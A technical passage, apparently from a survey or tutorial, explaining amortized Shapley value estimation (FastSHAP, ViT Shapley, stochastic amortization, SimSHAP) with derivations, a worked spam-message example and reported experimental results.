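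This is the wrong direction, since the prediction for word 1 should rise to 0.4. A single training step can easily move the predictions away from the Shapley values, so the method depends on the average over many steps moving them closer.

### Making the scores add up

Write $g=v(D)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_j\hat\phi_j$ for the efficiency gap, the amount by which the raw scores miss the required total. Normalization shares it out equally:

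$$\hat\phi_i\;\leftarrow\;\hat\phi_i+\frac{g}{d}$$

(An appendix to the FastSHAP paper prints this correction with a minus sign, but the plus sign in the main text is the right one.)

Normalization can't increase the total squared error. Let $e_i=\hat\phi_i-\phi_i$ be the error in score $i$, where $\phi_i$ is the exact Shapley value. The exact values have the right total, so the errors sum to $-g$ and their average is $\bar e=-g/d$. Adding $g/d$ to every score therefore subtracts the average error from each error. For any list of numbers,

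$$\sum_i e_i^2=\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2+d\,\bar e^2$$

so normalization reduces the squared error by exactly $d\,\bar e^2=g^2/d$. Jethani and colleagues give the geometric version. With three features, all the score vectors with the right total form a plane, and the exact Shapley values lie on it. Normalization moves the explainer's output to the nearest point of that plane. The move is at right angles to the plane, so by Pythagoras the new point is at least as close to the exact values as the old one.

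The guarantee applies to the total error, not to each score. If the raw scores for the spam message are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, they add up to 0.85, which is 0.15 too high. Normalization subtracts 0.05 from each and gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0. The squared error falls from 0.0125 to 0.005, and word 3's score is now exactly right. But word 2's score was right before and is now 0.05 too low.

Normalizing requires one extra run of the surrogate per explanation, on the full input. The surrogate's output on a completely masked input is the same for every $x$, so one can compute it once and store it.

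What does the loss produce without normalization? Let $r(S)=v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$ be the error that remains on subset $S$ when the scores are the exact Shapley values. These values minimize the loss among all scores with the right total. At such a minimum, moving a little credit from one feature to another can't reduce the loss, so the loss must be equally sensitive to every score. This means that

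$$\mathbb E\big[r(S)\,\mathbf 1_{i\in S}\big]=\lambda\quad\text{for every feature } i,$$

where $\mathbf 1_{i\in S}$ is 1 if $S$ contains $i$ and 0 otherwise. Now drop the requirement on the total and add a constant $c$ to every score. The derivative of the loss with respect to score $i$ becomes $-2\lambda+2c\,a$, where $a=\mathbb E[|S|\,\mathbf 1_{i\in S}]$. The subset distribution treats all features alike, so $a$ is also the same for every feature, and $c=\lambda/a$ makes all the derivatives zero at once. The loss is convex in the scores, so this is the minimum.

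The unconstrained optimum is therefore the exact Shapley values plus one shared constant $c$. In the spam game $\lambda=-0.067$ and $a=0.83$, so $c=-0.08$, which gives the unconstrained scores from the first section, 0.32, 0.22 and −0.08. Adding the constant preserves the ranking of the features and the differences between their scores, but changes the sum. The constant also varies with the input and class, so scores for different images are not comparable.

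Jethani and colleagues left out normalization in their image experiments and reported that the explanations were still high quality. Their image tests remove or insert patches in order of importance. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change that order, so the tests couldn't have detected such an offset. Users can still normalize the explainer's output afterwards, which recovers the exact Shapley values if the explainer was trained to the optimum.

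In theory, normalizing during training is equivalent to normalizing only when using the explainer, but in practice the choice made a large difference on tabular data. Jethani and colleagues also tried a softer alternative, adding a penalty of $\gamma g^2$ to the loss with $\gamma=0.1$. The numbers below are average distances from converged reference values, so lower is better.

| Normalization | Census | Census, with penalty | Bankruptcy | Bankruptcy, with penalty |
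|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and in use | 0.0229 | 0.0261 | 0.0295 | 0.0320 |
| Only in use | 0.0406 | 0.0452 | 0.0407 | 0.0473 |
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0513 | 0.0408 | 0.0474 |

On the bankruptcy data, normalizing during training cut the error by more than a quarter, while normalizing at the end barely reduced it. So the benefit there came from better relative scores, not from correcting the total.

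The shape of the loss probably explains this. If all 12 census scores are 0.01 too high, the total for a subset of six features is 0.06 too high, but if half are too high and half too low, most of the error cancels within a subset. For the same squared error in the scores, a shared offset raises the unnormalized loss about 25 times as much as errors that cancel, and about 400 times as much with the 96 features of the bankruptcy data. Gradient descent makes slow progress on a loss that is much steeper in one direction than in the others. Normalization removes the steep direction, whereas the penalty makes it steeper, which fits the penalty's poor results.

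Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) get the right total in another way in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*. Their model, ViaSHAP, learns the scores and sums them to make its own prediction, so the total needs no correction.

### The loss is the Shapley error in disguise

With normalized scores, the loss has an exact relation to the error one actually cares about. Take one input and let $\delta_i=\hat\phi_i-\phi_i$, so that the $\delta_i$ add up to zero. The explainer's error on subset $S$ is $r(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i$, and its expected square is

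$$\mathbb E\big[r(S)^2\big]-2\sum_i\delta_i\,\mathbb E\big[r(S)\,\mathbf 1_{i\in S}\big]+\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of the exact Shapley values. The middle term vanishes, because each expectation in it equals $\lambda$ and the $\delta_i$ sum to zero. To work out the last term, let $p_1$ be the probability that $S$ contains a given feature and $p_2$ the probability that it contains two given features. Expanding the square gives

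$$p_1\sum_i\delta_i^2+p_2\sum_{i\ne j}\delta_i\delta_j=(p_1-p_2)\sum_i\delta_i^2$$

because $\sum_{i\ne j}\delta_i\delta_j=-\sum_i\delta_i^2$ when the $\delta_i$ sum to zero.

What remains is $p_1-p_2$, the probability that $S$ contains feature $i$ but not feature $j$. The KernelSHAP weights give subsets of size $k$ a total probability of $d/\big(2H_{d-1}\,k(d-k)\big)$, where $H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$ is a harmonic number. A random subset of size $k$ contains $i$ but not $j$ with probability $k(d-k)/\big(d(d-1)\big)$. In the product the factor $k(d-k)$ cancels, so every size contributes the same amount, and the $d-1$ sizes together give $1/(2H_{d-1})$. Averaging over inputs and classes,

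$$\mathcal L(\theta)-\mathcal L^*=\frac{1}{2H_{d-1}}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\big(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values.

The formula holds in the spam game. The squared errors of the guess (0.35, 0.35, 0) on the six subsets add up to 0.17, so its loss is 0.17/6 = 0.02833. The exact values have a loss of 0.16/6 = 0.02667, which is 0.00167 lower. The squared Shapley error of the guess is $0.05^2+0.05^2=0.005$, and $2H_2=3$, so the formula also gives a gap of 0.005/3 = 0.00167.

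Since $\mathcal L^*$ does not depend on the explainer's weights, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the mean squared Shapley error divided by $2H_{d-1}$. On average, each training step therefore moves the weights in the same direction as it would with the exact Shapley values as labels, even though nobody has computed those values.

Covert, Kim and Lee proved a related theorem for ViT Shapley, which they train with the same loss:

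$$\mathbb E\big[\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|\,\big]\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\big(\mathcal L(\theta)-\mathcal L^*\big)}$$

For 196 patches, $2H_{d-1}$ is about 11.7. Their proof uses a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, but the theorem also follows directly from the identity, because an average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance. They describe the bound as loose. For normalized outputs, the only slack comes from this inequality, and it disappears if the explainer's error is equally large on all inputs.

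Covert, Kim and colleagues also suggest that training on this loss may become less effective in high dimensions, because the constant that links the loss to the error shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. But the constant shrinks slowly, since $2H_{d-1}$ grows only from 6 for 12 features to 11.7 for 196 and about 15 for a thousand, and the shrinkage scales the average gradient without changing its direction. A more plausible problem is that the useful part of the gradient shrinks while the random variation from sampling subsets doesn't shrink with it.

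### Why the theorem does not certify an explainer

Computing the theorem's error bound requires $\mathcal L^*$ as well as the loss on held-out inputs, and one can compute $\mathcal L^*$ only from the exact Shapley values. $\mathcal L^*$ is zero only if the value function is additive, meaning that no features interact, which is rarely true for a neural network.

Because $\mathcal L^*$ is at least zero, $\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\mathcal L(\theta)}$ is still a valid bound. In the spam game, this bound is 0.29 for the guess (0.35, 0.35, 0), whose true distance from the Shapley values is 0.07, and 0.28 for the exact Shapley values, so it hardly distinguishes a perfect explainer from a mediocre one. Covert, Kim and Lee agree that the theorem is unappealing as an evaluation metric, because the bound is loose and $\mathcal L^*$ is not known in advance. Even if $\mathcal L^*$ were known, the theorem would bound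 the average distance over inputs, not the distance for any particular photograph.

Subtracting one explainer's loss from another's cancels $\mathcal L^*$, leaving exactly the difference in their mean squared Shapley errors divided by $2H_{d-1}$. Covert, Kim and Lee therefore chose their architecture and training settings by the loss on a fixed set of held-out images and subsets. Apart from sampling noise, this selects the same explainer as a comparison with exact Shapley values would, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

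### Reducing the noise

For the guess (0.35, 0.35, 0), the average update over all six subsets raises word 1's score and lowers word 2's by the same amount, as it should. The update from subset {1} alone lowers word 1's score by six times as much. Even if the scores were exact, the update from a single subset would usually move them away from the correct values, because $r(S)$ is not zero. Jethani and colleagues reduce this variation in several ways.

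They average over a batch of inputs and over all classes. Using all classes takes no extra model evaluations, since one run of the surrogate gives the probabilities for every class and one run of the explainer gives all the scores.

Jethani and colleagues also draw several subsets for each input. The explainer still runs only once per input, so each additional subset requires only one more surrogate run. Averaging over subsets that share an input does not reduce the variation between inputs, so the variance of the gradient generally falls by less than the factor of $mb$ that they state for $b$ inputs with $m$ subsets each. Their formula becomes accurate late in training, once the average gradient on each input is close to zero. In their tests on four tabular datasets, more subsets per input generally brought the explainer closer to the converged references, and they chose 32 to 64.

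FastSHAP also samples each subset $S$ together with its complement $D\setminus S$, a technique called paired sampling that Covert and Lee had used to speed up KernelSHAP. With the same number of surrogate runs, pairing improved FastSHAP's accuracy on all four datasets for every number of subsets above one.

One can see why from the gradient. Let $\varepsilon(S)$ be the sum of the explainer's scores in $S$ minus $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$. For normalized scores, the gradient from $S$ is

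$$2\,\varepsilon(S)\,\Big(\mathbf 1_{i\in S}-\frac{|S|}{d}\Big)\quad\text{for feature } i$$

The bracket for the complement is the same with the opposite sign, so the two gradients add up to $2\big(\varepsilon(S)-\varepsilon(D\setminus S)\big)$ times the bracket for $S$. The sum therefore depends on the value function only through the difference $v(S)-v(D\setminus S)$.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) show in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that Shapley values depend only on this difference. Any value function splits into an odd part, $\tfrac12\big(v(S)-v(D\setminus S)\big)$, which changes sign when $S$ is swapped for its complement, and an even part, $\tfrac12\big(v(S)+v(D\setminus S)\big)$, which stays the same. The Shapley values of the even part are all zero, because whatever feature $i$ adds when it joins a subset $S$, it subtracts when it joins the other features outside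 $S$, and Shapley's formula gives both contributions the same weight. Pairing therefore removes the noise from a part of the value function that doesn't affect the Shapley values.

In the spam game, the explainer's guess (0.35, 0.35, 0) has errors $\varepsilon$ of 0.15 on {1} and 0.25 on {2, 3}. Training on {1} alone lowers the score of word 1, but training on the pair raises it. With the exact Shapley values, both errors are 0.2, so they cancel and the scores don't change. The errors also cancel for the other two pairs.

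This perfect cancellation occurs whenever features interact only in pairs, because the odd part is then additive apart from a constant. *PolySHAP* (2026) credits Mayer and Wüthrich with the corresponding result that KernelSHAP with paired sampling recovers the exact Shapley values of such games. It also proves that, for any value function, paired KernelSHAP returns the same estimates as a paired regression with an added term for every pair of features. *Shapley Values* (2025) derives the large-sample distribution of the paired estimate and proves that pairing is beneficial. When three or more features interact, some noise remains. The cancellation in the explainer's gradient also depends on normalizing during training, so FastSHAP's image runs would not have got its full benefit.

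### An explainer for vision transformers

For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used small explainers with two or three layers of 128 units. For images, they took a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layers with a layer that outputs a 14 × 14 grid of scores for each class.

Covert, Kim and Lee built their explainer from a vision transformer, a type of classifier that makes its prediction from an extra token called the class token. They replaced the classification layer with one more attention block and three fully connected layers, which turn each patch's token into one score per class. For ImageNette's ten classes, that makes 1,960 scores per image. They kept the class token because it helped, although they discard its output. They also found that passing the scores through a tanh function stabilized training. Tanh limits the scores to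 between −1 and 1, and the Shapley values always fall in that range because each is an average of differences between two probabilities.

Covert, Kim and Lee trained their explainer for 100 epochs with 64 images per batch and 32 paired subsets per image. On ImageNette's training images, that is about 30 million surrogate runs on masked images. They found that KernelSHAP needed about 300,000 to 1.2 million model evaluations per image to converge, even with paired sampling, so using it to label the same images would take roughly 3 to 11 billion evaluations. Each image contributes 3,200 subsets during training, not many more than the 2,440 that KernelSHAP uses by default for a single explanation. If the explainer is more accurate than an estimate made from 3,200 subsets of one image, the improvement has to come from what it learns on other images.

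Covert, Kim and Lee tried starting the explainer from the original classifier, from the surrogate and from a transformer trained on another task. The surrogate worked best, perhaps because it had already learned to make predictions from partial images. They also compared six designs on ImageNette:

| Explainer | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, backbone frozen | 4.332 | 4.351 |
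| Pretrained, all weights trained | 4.331 | 4.351 |
| Pretrained, backbone frozen, extra attention block | 4.319 | 4.339 |
| Pretrained, all weights trained, extra attention block | 4.309 | 4.318 |
| Vision transformer trained from scratch | 4.331 | 4.341 |
| U-Net (a convolutional network for image-to-image tasks) | 4.332 | 4.338 |

They conclude that fine-tuning an existing model is important. The table supports this only when the model also has the extra attention block. Without the block, the pretrained explainers did no better than a transformer trained from scratch on the validation images, and slightly worse on the test images. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

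All six losses lie within 1% of each other, which makes the choice of design look unimportant. This impression may be wrong, because most of each loss could be $\mathcal L^*$. If $\mathcal L^*$ were 4.30, the best design would have about a third of the mean squared Shapley error of the worst on the test images. If it were 4.0, the best design would have about nine tenths. The losses alone can't settle which is closer to the truth. (They are also too large to be plain squared errors between probabilities, so they presumably include a scaling factor.)

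The training method also worked with smaller and larger transformers. Covert, Kim and Lee trained explainers for the Tiny, Small, Base and Large versions on ImageNette and tested them by deleting patches, most important first, which should make the probability of the true class drop quickly. Averaged over the deletions, that probability was 0.457 with ViT-Tiny, against 0.602 for the best competing method, and 0.742 with ViT-Large, against 0.857. Because the classifier and the explainer changed size together, these results don't show whether a larger explainer would learn a given classifier's Shapley values more accurately.

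### Other uses of the loss

The derivation also applies to players other than image patches and table columns. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) uses the same loss and normalization to value training data. Its explainer takes an input and the label a model predicted for it, and outputs a score for each training example that measures how much the example contributed to the prediction. The identity still holds with $d$ as the number of training examples, and $2H_{d-1}$ is only about 20 even for ten thousand examples. However, the explainer's output grows in proportion to the training set, and the value function must give the prediction a model would make after training on only part of the data.

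*FW-Shapley* (2025) trains an estimator to predict weighted Shapley values, which can count contributions to small subsets more heavily than contributions to large ones. Its loss comes from a least-squares problem derived for these values. The factor $1/(2H_{d-1})$ applies only to the KernelSHAP weights, because no others make every subset size contribute equally to $p_1-p_2$.

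## Can a network learn from cheap, noisy Shapley estimates?

FastSHAP trains without Shapley value labels. Another option is to train on noisy labels that take much less computation. Labeling ImageNette's 9,469 training images with KernelSHAP takes about 9.5 billion model evaluations with a million sampled subsets per image, but about 4.8 million with 512 subsets per image. The 512-subset labels are inaccurate, but Covert, Kim and colleagues showed in 2024 that an explainer trained on them can become far more accurate than the labels themselves. They call the method stochastic amortization and note that earlier work on training explainers by regression had recommended exact or high-quality labels.

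### Regression onto a random target

The procedure is ordinary supervised learning. Run a sampler briefly on each training input $x$, store the resulting estimate $\tilde\phi(x)$ as a noisy label, and fit the explainer to the labels by squared error:

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\big\|\hat\phi(x;\theta)-\tilde\phi(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

We would like to minimize the true error, $\mathcal E(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\|\hat\phi(x;\theta)-\phi(x)\|^2\big]$, which depends on the exact values $\phi(x)$. The double bars mean that the squared differences are summed over the features.

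To relate the two, fix an input and write $\bar\phi$ for the average label that the sampler would give over many independent runs. Then $\hat\phi-\tilde\phi$ equals $(\hat\phi-\bar\phi)-(\tilde\phi-\bar\phi)$, and averaging its square over the sampler's random draws gives

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2=\|\hat\phi-\bar\phi\|^2-2\,(\hat\phi-\bar\phi)\cdot\mathbb E[\tilde\phi-\bar\phi]+\mathbb E\|\tilde\phi-\bar\phi\|^2$$

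The middle term is zero, because the labels average to $\bar\phi$ by definition. The last term is the variance of the label, which doesn't depend on the explainer. If the sampler is unbiased, $\bar\phi$ is the exact Shapley vector $\phi$. Averaging over inputs, with $N$ for the average label variance, leaves

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(\theta)=\mathcal E(\theta)+N$$

So the explainer that minimizes the noisy loss also minimizes the true error.

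In the spam game, a label from one random order is either (0.2, 0.5, 0) or (0.6, 0.1, 0), and the exact values, (0.4, 0.3, 0), are the average of the two. Each label is off by 0.2 on two words, so the label variance is $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$. An explainer that outputs the exact values therefore has a noisy loss of 0.08. The guess (0.35, 0.35, 0) has a loss of 0.045 against one label and 0.125 against the other, or 0.085 on average. This is 0.005 higher than the loss of the exact values, and 0.005 is the guess's squared error against those values.

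The same reasoning can be used to measure an explainer's accuracy without converged references. The method draws two independent labels for an input, subtracts each from the explainer's output, multiplies the two differences feature by feature and adds up the products. The two labels' errors are independent, so they cancel on average, leaving the true squared error. For the guess above, the four equally likely pairs of labels give 0.045, −0.075, −0.075 and 0.125, which average to 0.005. Two labels of 512 samples for each of the 1,963 ImageNette test images would take about 2 million evaluations, compared with 100 million for the converged references that Covert, Kim and colleagues computed on 100 images. The result for a single image would be too noisy to use, so the method can only measure an explainer's average accuracy over many images.

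### Where the averaging happens

The derivation assumes that the explainer's output for an input doesn't depend on that input's particular label, which can fail in training. If the training set contains the spam message once, with the label (0.2, 0.5, 0), the explainer gets the same wrong target in every epoch, and a flexible enough network will eventually reproduce it.

The noise therefore has to cancel across inputs. Many similar messages have similar Shapley values but independent label errors, so a network that fits them all with one smooth function ends up near the average of their labels. This works only if the training set has enough similar inputs and training stops before the network memorizes individual labels. Covert, Kim and colleagues used the loss on separate validation images to decide when to stop, with labels from independent runs of the same sampler.

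Too much label noise can keep the explainer from learning, and it is hard to know in advance how much computation the labels need for a given accuracy.

### Bias stays, variance costs steps

Suppose now that the labels are biased, and let $B=\mathbb E\|\bar\phi-\phi\|^2$ be the squared bias averaged over inputs. Covert, Kim and colleagues prove that

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal L}(\theta)-N}-\sqrt{B}\Big)^2\;\le\;\mathcal E(\theta)\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal L}(\theta)-N}+\sqrt{B}\Big)^2$$

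This is the triangle inequality applied to the explainer's output, the average label and the exact Shapley values. The first square root is the typical distance from the output to the average label, and $\sqrt B$ is the typical distance from the average label to the exact values. Training reduces the first distance. Once that distance reaches zero, the true error equals $B$, and more training on the same kind of label can't reduce the error further.

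A sampler can therefore give good estimates and still be a bad source of labels. For example, a sampler that always returned (0.45, 0.25, 0) for the spam message would have a squared error of 0.005, a sixteenth of the expected error of one random order. It would be the better choice for anyone who needs a single estimate. But an explainer trained on its output would learn (0.45, 0.25, 0), while one trained on random orders can in principle learn the exact values.

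Variance slows training. Covert, Kim and colleagues prove this for a linear explainer, whose output is a weight matrix times the input vector $x$, when the average label is also a linear function of $x$. After $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent,

$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde{\mathcal L}(\bar\theta_T)\big]-N\;\le\;\frac{4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_p)\,\big(N_q+4\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_q)\,D^2\big)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_p)\,(T+1)}$$

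Here $\bar\theta_T$ is an average of the weights over all steps that favours the later ones, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the true weight matrix. $\Sigma_p$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs, $\mathrm{Tr}$ is its trace, and $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. $N_q$ is the label variance and $\Sigma_q$ is the average of $xx^\top$, both with each input weighted by its squared length. This weighting arises because a linear model's gradient multiplies the label error by the input, so long inputs amplify the noise.

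For unbiased labels, the left side is the true error, so the theorem guarantees that the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$. The bracket adds the label noise to a term that remains even with exact labels. If these terms are equal, noise at most doubles the number of steps needed to guarantee a given error.

The theorem also suggests how to spend a fixed budget of $C$ model evaluations. Suppose that each label averages $m$ independent draws of one evaluation each. The label variance is then $N_q/m$, and the budget pays for $T=C/m$ labels. Write $K$ for the noise-free term. The bound becomes proportional to

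$$\Big(\frac{N_q}{m}+K\Big)\frac{m}{C}=\frac{N_q+Km}{C}$$

which is smallest when $m$ is as small as possible. On this calculation, many very poor labels are better than a few good ones. It assumes that there are always new inputs to label and that the training steps themselves are free.

### Choosing a source of labels

Covert, Kim and colleagues tested three samplers. Permutation sampling is unbiased. KernelSHAP has a small bias that shrinks as the number of sampled subsets grows. SGD-Shapley, by Simon and Vincent, uses gradient descent on sampled subsets to solve KernelSHAP's regression problem for each input, and earlier work had found that its estimates are clearly biased.

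The experiment separated bias from total error. After careful tuning, SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three samplers, but the explainer trained on its labels did worse than those labels on all four measures (squared error, two correlations with the reference, and how often the signs agreed). Explainers trained on labels from permutation sampling and KernelSHAP improved on their labels.

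Covert, Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to bias, but bias explains only part of it. The labels have expected error $B+N$, so an explainer that learned the average label perfectly would have error $B$ and be at least as accurate as the labels. The explainer's predictions were less accurate than the labels, so it must also have failed to learn the average label. Perhaps SGD-Shapley's systematic errors are harder to predict from an image than the Shapley values are.

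Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP also need a minimum number of model evaluations per label. With 196 patches, one complete permutation takes 195 evaluations, and KernelSHAP's regression has 195 free scores, so it needs at least 195 subsets to have a unique solution.

### What happened on ImageNette

For these tests the explainer had the same design as ViT Shapley and started from the classifier's weights. Each training image got one label. The explainer's predictions were much more accurate than its labels at every label quality tested. At the lowest quality, where labels came from 512 KernelSHAP samples, its squared error against the million-sample references was about the same as that of KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples, roughly 40 times as many. Across all the label qualities, the explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. It also improved on its labels for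 images it hadn't been trained on.

Covert, Kim and colleagues included the computation used to train the explainer when they compared it with KernelSHAP. Training for one epoch takes about as much computation per image as 3.65 runs of the classifier, so 50 epochs add about 183 runs. They therefore gave KernelSHAP 2,440 samples per image and the explainer's labels 2,257. At equal total computation, the explainer had lower error for every training set from 250 images to about 10,000, and its advantage grew with the size of the set. On unseen images, it had lower error for most sizes.

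The result for small training sets is open to some doubt because the total computation leaves out the validation labels, which took as many samples per image as the training labels. If Covert, Kim and colleagues labelled all 1,962 images in ImageNette's validation set, this took nearly eight times as much computation as labelling 250 training images, but only about a fifth as much as labelling the full training set. They say that the benefit remains when validation is included, which is easy to believe for the full training set.

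Most of these comparisons are on the training images themselves, so amortization is useful for more than future inputs. Someone who has already run KernelSHAP on a whole dataset can fit an explainer to the results and replace them with its predictions. No matter when Covert, Kim and colleagues stopped the sampler, this step made the estimates significantly better for very little extra computation.

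### Against FastSHAP at equal computation

Covert, Kim and colleagues also trained the same architecture with the FastSHAP loss, using 32 subsets per image at each step for 100 epochs, and recorded its error after each epoch. For stochastic amortization, they used permutation-sampling labels at five levels of quality. The two methods had similar error for the same total computation, and both were far more accurate than KernelSHAP run separately on each image. FastSHAP had slightly lower error than stochastic amortization when both used the most computation.

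The comparison used one dataset and one architecture, and its labels came only from permutation sampling. Still, the tie makes sense, because the average gradient of FastSHAP's loss also points along the gradient of the true Shapley error. Both methods are therefore regressions onto the exact values with noise added.

FastSHAP runs the surrogate throughout training, about 3,200 times per image over 100 epochs, and a second training run with another learning rate repeats that work unless one stores the surrogate's outputs. Noisy Shapley estimates computed in advance can be reused as labels in any number of training runs. Since the explainer usually converged in fewer than 25 epochs, another run on the same labels takes about as much computation as 90 classifier runs per image. However, FastSHAP draws new subsets in every epoch, so it has no fixed label errors to memorize. Covert, Kim and colleagues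 see the main advantages of their method as its simplicity and its ability to use any unbiased sampler.

### SimSHAP

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, arrived at a similar method independently. Their explainer, SimSHAP, also learns by squared error from noisy estimates, but it computes a new estimate at every training step from a handful of subsets. For $M$ subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ drawn with the KernelSHAP weights, one can write the label as

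$$\tilde\phi_i=\frac{v(D)-v(\varnothing)}{d}+\frac{2H_{d-1}}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\Big(\mathbf 1_{i\in S_k}-\frac{|S_k|}{d}\Big)\,v(S_k)$$

with the harmonic number $H_{d-1}$ from the FastSHAP identity. Every feature starts with an equal share of the total. Each sampled subset then moves credit from the features outside it to the features inside it, in proportion to the subset's value. What one feature gains the others lose, so every label satisfies efficiency.

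The formula works with a single subset, so it doesn't need a minimum of 195 evaluations, but its labels can be far off. In the spam game, drawing the subset {1, 2}, whose value is 0.7, gives the label (0.93, 0.93, −1.17). The labels average to exactly (0.4, 0.3, 0) over all six subsets, but their variance is 0.50. Drawing a subset together with its complement takes two evaluations and reduces the variance to 0.17. One random order also takes two evaluations and has a variance of 0.08.

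Zhang and colleagues show that FastSHAP's loss is also a squared distance to the Shapley values, but with the errors weighted differently. SimSHAP uses the plain squared distance and needs no normalization. This saves the extra model run that normalization takes, but the predicted scores are not guaranteed to add up exactly.

There is a further difference, which shows up in the gradients. For a single subset $S$, half of SimSHAP's gradient for feature $i$ is

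$$\hat\phi_i-\frac{v(D)-v(\varnothing)}{d}-2H_{d-1}\Big(\mathbf 1_{i\in S}-\frac{|S|}{d}\Big)v(S)$$

Half of FastSHAP's gradient for normalized scores, scaled up by $2H_{d-1}$ so that the two are comparable, is

$$2H_{d-1}\Big(\mathbf 1_{i\in S}-\frac{|S|}{d}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j\in S}\hat\phi_j+v(\varnothing)-v(S)\Big)$$

Both average to $\hat\phi_i-\phi_i$. But FastSHAP multiplies the bracket by the explainer's error on the subset, and SimSHAP multiplies it by the subset's whole value. As the explainer improves, its scores account for more of $v(S)$, so FastSHAP's noise shrinks while SimSHAP's stays the same. In the spam game, with an explainer that already outputs the exact values, the variance of FastSHAP's scaled gradient is 0.16 for one subset and zero for a subset paired with its complement. The corresponding variances for SimSHAP are 0.50 and 0.17.

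Zhang and colleagues trained SimSHAP on the census, news and bankruptcy tables for 1,000 epochs, drawing 64 subsets per input. Its estimates were about as far from converged reference values as FastSHAP's. SimSHAP needed more epochs but took less time to train, at 7.5 minutes against 11.1 on the census data and 7.6 against 16.2 on the news data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they split each image into 256 squares of four pixels. SimSHAP took 324 minutes to train on these images, and FastSHAP took 98. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the larger number of masked images SimSHAP needed, as one would expect given its noisier gradients.

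They had no converged reference values for the photographs, so they scored the methods by inserting or deleting pixels in order of importance. On insertion, where higher is better, SimSHAP scored 0.757 and FastSHAP 0.748. On deletion, where lower is better, SimSHAP scored −0.302 and FastSHAP −0.133. The insertion gap is too small to be meaningful, because SimSHAP's score varied between 0.695 and 0.767 as they increased the training data from 24% to 40% of the images.

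### Why Banzhaf values and LIME were harder

Stochastic amortization needs only an unbiased sampler, so in principle it works for other explanations. Covert, Kim and colleagues tried two. The Banzhaf value is like the Shapley value except that it weights every subset equally:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}}=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

LIME fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on masked inputs, as KernelSHAP does, but with different weights and no constraint on the sum of the attributions.

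For Banzhaf values, the explainer had a lower squared error than its labels but ranked the patches of each image less accurately. This happened because most images had Banzhaf scores close to zero and a few had much larger ones. Squared error depends mostly on those few images, so an explainer can get a low error by fitting them and predicting roughly zero for the rest.

The scale varies so much because nearly all subsets of 196 patches contain about half of them, with about 95% containing between 84 and 112. A classifier that recognizes a large object from half the image hardly changes its output when it gets one more patch. Shapley values give every subset size equal weight, including the small ones where a patch still matters, and by the efficiency property they add up to the full change in the prediction. Covert, Kim and colleagues call the resulting consistency of scale an unexpected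 advantage.

As a remedy, they rescaled every label to length one. This made the explainer's rankings better than those of its labels, but its squared error was now worse. Rescaling also introduces bias, since the scaling factor comes from the noisy label. The results for LIME were similar, with a modest improvement in the rankings when the labels were very noisy.

### Valuing training data

In data valuation, the players are training examples and the score is the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of them, so every draw requires training a model. Covert, Kim and colleagues trained an explainer on labels from 50 draws per example for 10,000 examples of particle-physics data, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the converged values. On CIFAR-10 with five draws, the correlation was 0.81 for the explainer and 0.58 for the labels it was trained on. Their explainer takes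 one example and outputs its value, so its size doesn't grow with the dataset. *Fast-DataShapley*, whose output grows with the dataset, uses shortcuts such as valuing groups of examples and reports that these make training more than 100 times faster.

### Many poor labels or a few good ones?

Covert, Kim and colleagues left this trade-off to future work. Their theorem favours many poor labels, but only for linear explainers with an unlimited supply of inputs. A direct test on a neural network comes from another field. *PTNO* (2026) trains a network to predict how particles travel through a scene, a problem usually solved by simulating many random particle paths. One version learned from a million scenes with four samples per pixel, which gave labels with a typical relative error of 94%. The other learned from 10,000 scenes with 10,000 samples per pixel, which reduced the error to 1.9%. After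 the same number of training steps, the network trained on the noisier labels was more accurate, with a similarity score of 0.917 against 0.889 (a perfect match scores 1), although its labels had taken a twenty-fifth of the computation.

This strategy is easy to apply to computer-generated scenes because one can always make more. To explain a classifier of medical scans, one has only the existing scans. Even in *PTNO*, more scenes improved accuracy only up to about 500,000, and the benefit depended on the training loss. When no more inputs are available, one can either store more accurate labels or compute new noisy ones in every epoch.

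New labels can take very little compute to produce. Alkhatib and colleagues retrained ViaSHAP, their model that predicts by summing its own Shapley values, with between 1 and 128 sampled subsets per input and kept the other settings fixed. The number of subsets mattered less than the weight of the Shapley loss in training, and one subset per input was enough to train the model well. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that more subsets per input improved accuracy by less and less on tabular data, and that using more than eight brought no significant gain on CIFAR-10.

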